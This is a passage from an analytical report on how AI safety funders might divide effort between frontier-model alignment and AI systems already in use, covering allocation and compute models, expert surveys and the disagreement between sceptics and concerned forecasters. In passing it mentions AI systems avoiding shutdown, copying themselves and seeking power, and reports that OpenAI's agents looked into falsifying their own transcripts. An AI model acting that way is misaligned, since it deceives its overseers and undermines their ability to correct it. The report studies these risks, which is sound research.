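| F | Spillover | Frontier units | Installed-base units | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 16.9 | 3.1 | 53.7 |
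| 100 | A quarter | 20 | 0 | 44.1 |
| 10 | None | 7.7 | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | A quarter | 11.0 | 9.0 | 7.7 |

In the second row, all the effort goes to the frontier because 20 units there also achieve as much for the installed base as five units applied to it directly. Spillover in the other direction, such as test cases from the broker's logs, would favour the installed base.

A foundation usually can't reassign all 20 units, and this can reverse the answer. Suppose F is 100 and there is no spillover, but other people have already put 18 units into frontier work and 2 into the installed base. One more unit would prevent a loss of about 2.4 on the installed base, compared with about 2.0 on the frontier. The next unit should therefore go to the installed base, even though the frontier was five times as dangerous before any of this work.

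Someone who is unsure about F can minimise the expected loss by using the average of F, because the loss is proportional to F. A person who thinks 10 and 100 equally likely should use 55, which gives 14.5 units to the frontier and 5.5 to the installed base if there is no spillover. This is much closer to the split for F = 100, because mistakes do more harm if the danger is large.

The two sides dispute nearly every input, but they differ most over F because they disagree about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. They also disagree about the 0.05, which stands for how well frontier research works. Reducing it to 0.01 lowers the frontier's best share from 16.9 to 12.4 units if F is 100, and from 7.7 to 1.5 if F is 10. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably set the 0.2 higher than the AI Futures Project would, because they expect safeguards outside the model to keep working as AI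 improves. The right spillover figure depends on how many products in use receive the developer's improvements.

The model also assumes that each unit of work removes the same fraction of the remaining loss. But if alignment protects people only once researchers have solved it almost completely, the first ten units might achieve nothing, with almost all the benefit coming from the last few. A funder who believes that should either make a very large commitment to frontier work, probably together with others, or spend the money elsewhere.

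### Computing power for safety research

Frontier safety work needs computing power as well as people. A developer that uses more computing power for safety has less for serving customers or building stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks which of those two uses it should be taken from. This question is narrower than how to divide effort between frontier models and systems in use, but it concerns a large input to safety work that counts of papers and grants leave out.

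Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one developer during an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top experts at everything. The developer initially devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the probability of a permanent loss of control is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A regulator tries to lower this probability without delaying any capability by more than 12 months or reducing the services customers receive during the period by more than 11.5%.

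In the model, the danger at any moment is

(danger of having a model this capable + danger of making it more capable) × e^(−S)

where S is the safety knowledge built up so far. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves all later danger. Taking computing power from customers adds to S without delaying new capabilities. Taking it from capability research also gives S more time to grow before each new capability arrives. But people then live longer with each dangerous model, and customers wait longer for better ones.

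Gan finds that the better source of computing power for extra safety research depends on how much computing power can serve customers once capability research is finished. If customers would then receive more than 63.5% of it, finishing soon is valuable to them, so the extra safety research should draw on their current share. Below that threshold, it is better to slow capability research and use some of its computing power. The threshold rises when the regulator lets customers lose more services, because each further cut hurts them more.

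In these calculations, extra safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe more when it is concentrated early. Raising safety's share of computing power to a constant 14.8%, by taking it from customer services, lowers the probability from 75% to 57.7%. Concentrating the extra work early lowers it to about 51% for the same loss of services. Under this early approach, the developer starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and returns to 5% halfway through the growth in capability. If the probability at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the early approach lowers it to about 14%.

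Gan also compares the model with Anthropic's accounts. At least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, when capability research takes more than 64% of computing power, some of that power should always move to other uses. The 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be below 64%. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026, but it relied on rough labels to separate safety from other research.

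In the model, Gan assumes that half of the developer's initial rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, for instance because the developer learns from studying models it has already deployed. Nobody has measured this share, but if it were nine tenths, extra computing power for safety would add little, and slowing capability research would always be the cheaper choice. So the more a developer can learn from its existing products, the stronger the case for giving it time to do so.

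Gan presents the percentages as consequences of assumptions, not forecasts, and funders should treat them the same way. They also depend on the danger ending after the 18 months. If it continues at full strength, a constant safety share of 14.5% leaves the probability of catastrophe at about 99%.

### Working early or late

Gan's result favours early work, and so do most of the five general considerations that the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). One favours waiting, because people can better judge what work will help once a danger is close. But changing a field's direction is easier before it has gone far, a researcher who learns a skill early can use it for longer, and an early recruit can recruit others. Some work also has what Ord calls serial depth: its steps have to follow one another, so adding people later can't make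 up for a late start.

Ord concluded that over the following decade, which has now ended, people should do more to set the field's direction, improve their own skills and help the field grow. He was also thinking about work over several decades, whereas Amodei worries about a disaster within a year.

Whether to train more people first depends on how soon the danger arrives. If it arrives in T years, a team that starts work immediately does T team-years of work. If the team instead spends the first year training two more teams, the three together do 3 × (T − 1), which is more only if T is over one and a half years. With five years left, training first gives 12 team-years instead of 5, but with one year left it gives none. A foundation that takes Amodei's timetable seriously should therefore hire people who already have the skills. One that expects AI to spread gradually has time to train engineers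 for schools and hospitals.

Amodei's criticism of the 2023 calls for a pause suggests that nearsightedness is a problem mainly for alignment research. In the main calculation, Gan assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value as models improve. If early findings stop applying to later models, the argument for concentrating work at the start weakens. Early effort is therefore safer spent on interpretability methods that researchers can reuse on each new model than on a fix for one model's behaviour.

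Work on AI systems already in use also varies in how many steps have to happen in sequence. The broker can limit its assistant's permissions in an afternoon, so it could wait for better advice, but it is exposed in the meantime. A law that requires laboratories to screen DNA orders takes many more steps. Legislators have to agree on it, officials have to write standards, and companies then have to install the equipment and train staff. If a foundation expects such a law to matter in three years, it probably has to pay for the groundwork now.

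### Who can do which work

The best use of a team also depends on what its members can do and what others will let them see. Suppose an alignment team would prevent 4 units of harm if a developer gave it access to an unreleased model, and 1 unit if it had to use downloadable models. If the same team would prevent 2 units by working on systems in use, and p is its chance of getting access, it should choose alignment research only if

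4p + 1 × (1 − p) > 2

which requires p to be more than one third. A famous research group may well have such a chance, but a new team at a small university probably doesn't. A team of network security engineers would have different numbers and might do more good at a hospital even if everyone agreed that frontier models were the greater danger.

Funders can also try to raise p. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to frontier models, and one respondent to their survey wanted support to go to independent researchers and academic laboratories that lacked it. Money alone can't secure access to an unreleased model, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to admit outside evaluators could make outside frontier work more valuable, if those evaluators can examine what they need and publish their findings.

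Teams that study AI systems in use lack data more than they lack models. Strauss and colleagues write that developers hold the records of users' requests, safety incidents and failures that outsiders would need to measure harm. They propose that companies share privacy-protected logs, with small samples for academics and fuller access for approved auditors. Companies would need some legal protection, since the shared records could expose them to lawsuits. Banks already work under a comparable arrangement. They must report suspicious transactions, and the law protects them when they do so in good faith.

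Even the developers see only some of the AI systems in use. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not businesses that built products on its models. Clio would not have covered the broker's assistant. Many AI systems don't run on a frontier developer's computers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

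Cloud companies, product makers and firms like the broker therefore hold much of the data. They can study their own systems without a frontier developer's permission. A team that persuaded a few hundred brokers to pool their records of attacks and near misses could produce evidence that no developer has. The team would need lawyers and insurance experts more than alignment researchers, so it might not take anyone away from frontier work.

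## Why researchers weigh the two so differently

In the allocation model, a tenfold difference in the estimated danger from frontier models shifted nearly half the effort. People who have studied the question for weeks give estimates that differ by more than a hundredfold. More facts about incidents and patches might narrow the gap a little, but much of it comes from what people expect AI to become, how they treat uncertain estimates, how they were trained and what they stand to gain.

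### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for patterns in what AI experts believe. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Participants reported how well they knew eight technical terms and rated nine statements about AI, then read one of four short texts and rated the statements again.

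Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Those who hold the opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and want technical researchers to worry about catastrophe.

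These are average ratings before the reading, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement, paraphrased | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
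| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics are only 0.36 points apart on whether such drives will emerge, but 1.64 points apart on whether people could turn the AI off. Someone who trusts the off switch will want a team to improve switches, permissions and logs at firms like the insurance broker, while someone who doesn't will want the team to make the model itself trustworthy. Field didn't ask respondents how they would divide money, so the link between their views and these priorities is an inference.

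The two views are also less opposed than their names suggest. Academics' average rating was close to 3, or neutral, on most statements, and the averages for safety researchers come from about ten people at most.

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew a good deal about it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

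But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their worry could explain their familiarity with the arguments. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The short texts barely changed anyone's mind, though five minutes of reading is a limited test.

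### Eight weeks of discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a much stronger test in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, and two specialists. The other eleven were concerned specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

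Hardly anyone switched sides in the debate that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

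Rosenberg and colleagues judged that the sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's case well, which is evidence against the idea that sceptics simply don't know the arguments. However, one reader of their post noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Unfamiliarity can't explain much about the views of people who spent 80 hours on the subject, though it may still explain those of a machine-learning researcher who has never looked into it.

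The final estimates differ by a factor of about 170. If the groups differed by that much in their estimates of the danger from frontier models, they could disagree about where to put all 20 units of effort in the allocation model.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concerned participant puts the risk at 20%. A certain test of AI models would move her to 25% if the result is bad and 15% if it is good, and she thinks both equally likely. On average she expects to stay at 20%. A sceptic who gives a bad result only a 10% chance expects her to end up at

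0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 15% = 16%

Researchers on the two sides can expect the answer to a question to narrow their disagreement only if they predict different answers. Each side then expects the result to change the other's view more than its own.

One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. One of the top questions was expected to close about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair, or roughly 5%. The concerned participants most wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably close to such a demonstration, but it did not lead Narayanan and Kapoor to put alignment first.

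The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Someone who expects it in 2450 can reasonably leave most alignment research to future generations.

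### What forecasters said in 2026

More recent surveys suggest that how much forecasters disagree depends a good deal on the size of the disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters, who made up most of the sceptics in 2023, were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about disasters of this size. Forecasters most often mentioned errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as causes, so people who disagree about extinction could probably still agree on protecting systems such as power grids.

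The institute also asked how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Expectations about speed therefore matter, but this fivefold difference is far too small to explain the 170-fold gap, even allowing for the different people and definitions.

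Track records don't settle the matter yet either. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute checked 38 of the forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on questions that resolved by mid-2025.

Experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A funder who relies on one expert's central estimate and ignores that expert's uncertainty will be overconfident, even if the funder has chosen the right expert.

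### Risks that may be zero

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to general views about the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give a more principled reason for caution about such arguments. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers estimated a 2% chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032. Its path would either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the question. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the number mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation probably won't resolve that uncertainty.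 Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may actually be zero and research could establish whether it is. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, because it rests on assumptions about future AI systems that may be false.

They also reject the usual way of acting on such a risk, which is to multiply its probability by the size of the loss. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability. A car insurer can estimate risk from records of past accidents, and an astronomer can use physics. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has no similar past events and no reliable theory, so any estimate is a personal guess. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while three quarters of superforecasters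 put it at 1% or less.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is only weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is identical except for never giving a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with 95% confidence which was better. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they show over time who predicts AI progress accurately. That seems right for questions that resolve in a year or two, but it doesn't answer the objection about extinction.

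The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction between speculative and other risks is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, with the middle half of Metaculus estimates for one before 2050 running from 16% to 40%. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put either risk at 0% or 100%, and everyone else must rely on judgement. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is the harder case but considers this a difference of degree. It also recalls that in early 2020 some people dismissed a COVID pandemic as too speculative because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread as well elsewhere as it had in China. Some scares do come to nothing, but great uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify ignoring it.

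The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose there is a 90% chance that catastrophic misalignment is impossible, and a 10% chance that it is a real danger with a 20% probability of happening. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20% = 2%

Allowing for the possibility that the true risk is zero lowers the estimate, but not to a negligible level. Narayanan and Kapoor can still question the 10% and 20% figures, because nobody has a good explanation of where they came from.

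Their distinction is also useful because research might show whether a speculative risk is real. Suppose the catastrophe would cost 1,000 and a precaution that costs 15 would halve its probability. At a risk of 2%, the precaution prevents an expected loss of only 10, so it isn't worth buying. But if a test could show whether the danger is real, a funder could buy the precaution only in that case. It would then prevent an expected loss of 100, a net gain of 85. Since the danger has a 10% chance of being real, the test is worth up to 8.5. Even someone who would refuse to pay for the precaution should therefore be willing to pay for some research into whether frontier models are dangerous, as long as the answer would arrive in time to act on it.

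Another option is to give a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, so a single probability may be the wrong tool. Its example is a die with a star on one known face and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 but could be as high as 4 in 6. A foundation that thought this way would look for a division of effort it could defend at both ends of the range.

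Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also limited to public policy, where a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. They say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and they describe research funding as an area where compromise is healthy. A foundation that hires five researchers doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, so their argument is much stronger against a ban or a licensing scheme than against funding another alignment team.

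### Professions that seldom meet

Researchers' training also affects which arguments they find natural. Field cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophy approaches to AI safety. Engineers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse, much as the downstream safety tradition does. Those who take the philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that don't fit today's systems. They will tend to see the broker's leaking assistant as a distraction from something much worse, whereas engineers will tend to see it as the real problem.

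The AI Futures Project points out that ordinary cybersecurity relies on some convenient assumptions: defenders know who some of their friends are, their enemies won't spend a state's resources on one small victim, and no hacker will overthrow the legal system. A firm also doesn't need to wonder whether its spam filter is working against it. Security engineers who have seen these assumptions hold throughout their careers may find it odd to worry about the loyalty of their own software. The worry seems less odd now that OpenAI's agents have looked into how to falsify their own transcripts.

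Alignment researchers can have the opposite weakness. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew slightly less about practical machine-learning concepts than other respondents did. Someone who mainly thinks about superintelligence may well overlook an unsecured server.

The best evidence that research communities work separately comes from a study of safety and ethics research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped which researchers write papers together. Safety here means work on scaled-up intelligence, deception and existential risk, while ethics means work on present harms, social bias and flaws in how companies build their products. More than 80% of collaborations were between researchers in the same community.

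This figure needs a comparison. If a share *a* of researchers belonged to one community and everybody chose co-authors at random, the share of collaborations within a community would be about

a² + (1 − a)²

If researchers chose co-authors at random, 50% of collaborations would fall within a community if the two communities were equal in size, but 82% would if one had nine tenths of the researchers. The 80% figure therefore doesn't prove a divide by itself. Better evidence is Roytburg and Miller's finding that researchers from different communities were farther apart in the network and harder to reach through chains of co-authors.

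The study covers ethics researchers but not security engineers, who also work on systems in use. Security engineers may be even more separate from alignment researchers than ethics researchers are, since many of them don't publish papers. This matters because people seem to learn partly from those around them. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If alignment researchers and security engineers each talk mostly among themselves, both groups can keep their views for a long time without being unreasonable.

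### What each group stands to gain

People on both sides accuse the other of self-interest, and both accusations are plausible. Each group involved could gain from either target:

| Group | What it could gain from a focus on frontier models | What it could gain from a focus on systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | A reputation for powerful models, and influence over safety research | Less blame, because responsibility for failures moves to customers |
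| Academics | Prestige, and access to unreleased models for a few | Subjects they can study without a developer's permission |
| Security companies | Alarming news that helps to sell defences | Direct sales of filters, monitoring and advice |
| Funders | A chance to help prevent an enormous disaster | Results that they can count and report |

Nobody has measured how strongly these interests affect anyone's judgement. On the developers' side, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at around 10% to 25% while their companies continue to build more powerful AI. A critic can take this as advertising, but it also fits Amodei's stated belief that stopping is infeasible, so it is weak evidence either way.

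Narayanan and Kapoor describe pressures within the safety community. People often go into AI because they believe it can change the world, then spend their time with others who believe the same. They write that giving a high estimate of the chance of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Their own side has interests too. They acknowledge that some opponents of California's AI safety bill were companies protecting themselves, although others were scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a reason to defend the normal technology view, since they named their newsletter after it and, according to AI as Normal Technology, planned to finish a book about it in late 2026.

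Incentives evidently don't determine everything these researchers write, since both sides have changed their minds in public. Narayanan and Kapoor made substantial concessions in September 2026. When three members of the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, their median forecasts for AI that matches top humans at almost everything were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025 they had moved them to 2030, 2035 and 2033, which made their best-known scenario look less likely.

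Funders get less scrutiny, perhaps because so many researchers depend on them. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy came to treat AI safety as a priority. Open Philanthropy's "shallow investigation" consisted of informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already warned about global catastrophes. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, concluded that no academic field was the recognised authority on the subject. The organisation also practised "hits-based" giving, which accepts many failures for a few very large successes.

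Asking mainly people who are already worried is a poor way to find out whether the worry is justified, but a funder that waits for an established field will never help to start one. Hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the chance of a few large successes, also suits frontier work, where success would be enormous but hard to detect. A public agency that has to justify each grant would probably rather make a thousand small firms measurably safer.

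### The joint essay of November 2025

In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted an essay on what they agreed about, and Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in the magazine Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its other authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, wrote AI 2027.

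They organise much of the essay around "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they can do faster and more cheaply. All five broadly accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and they agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. They also expect AI to reach expert level on most existing benchmarks soon, though it may still fail at simple jobs such as booking a flight, so a record benchmark score is weak evidence for either side.

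They agree on much of the safety work a foundation could pay for. They consider alignment unsolved and want more research on it, including interpretability and ways to supervise systems more capable than people. They also think nobody should rely on alignment as the only or last defence. In their view, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly, and current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. They want independent audits during and after training, better protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what companies are doing. The broker's safety worker and the developer's alignment researcher could both find support for their work in this list.

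Researchers still disagree about whether safeguards outside the model will keep working as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, because they disagree about how strong AGI could arise. AI 2027 argues that companies could build it largely by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would slow its development and give people time to respond.

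Some evidence could still change minds. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls an interview in which Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's dots are an attempt at one, though users still have to confirm every payment. Narayanan and Kapoor also say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI enters the loop of self-improvement that the AI Futures Project expects. That would happen inside a developer, possibly long before any customer noticed. All five authors say such rapid progress would be dangerous if secret, and they want the public to learn quickly about the newest models and their safety incidents.
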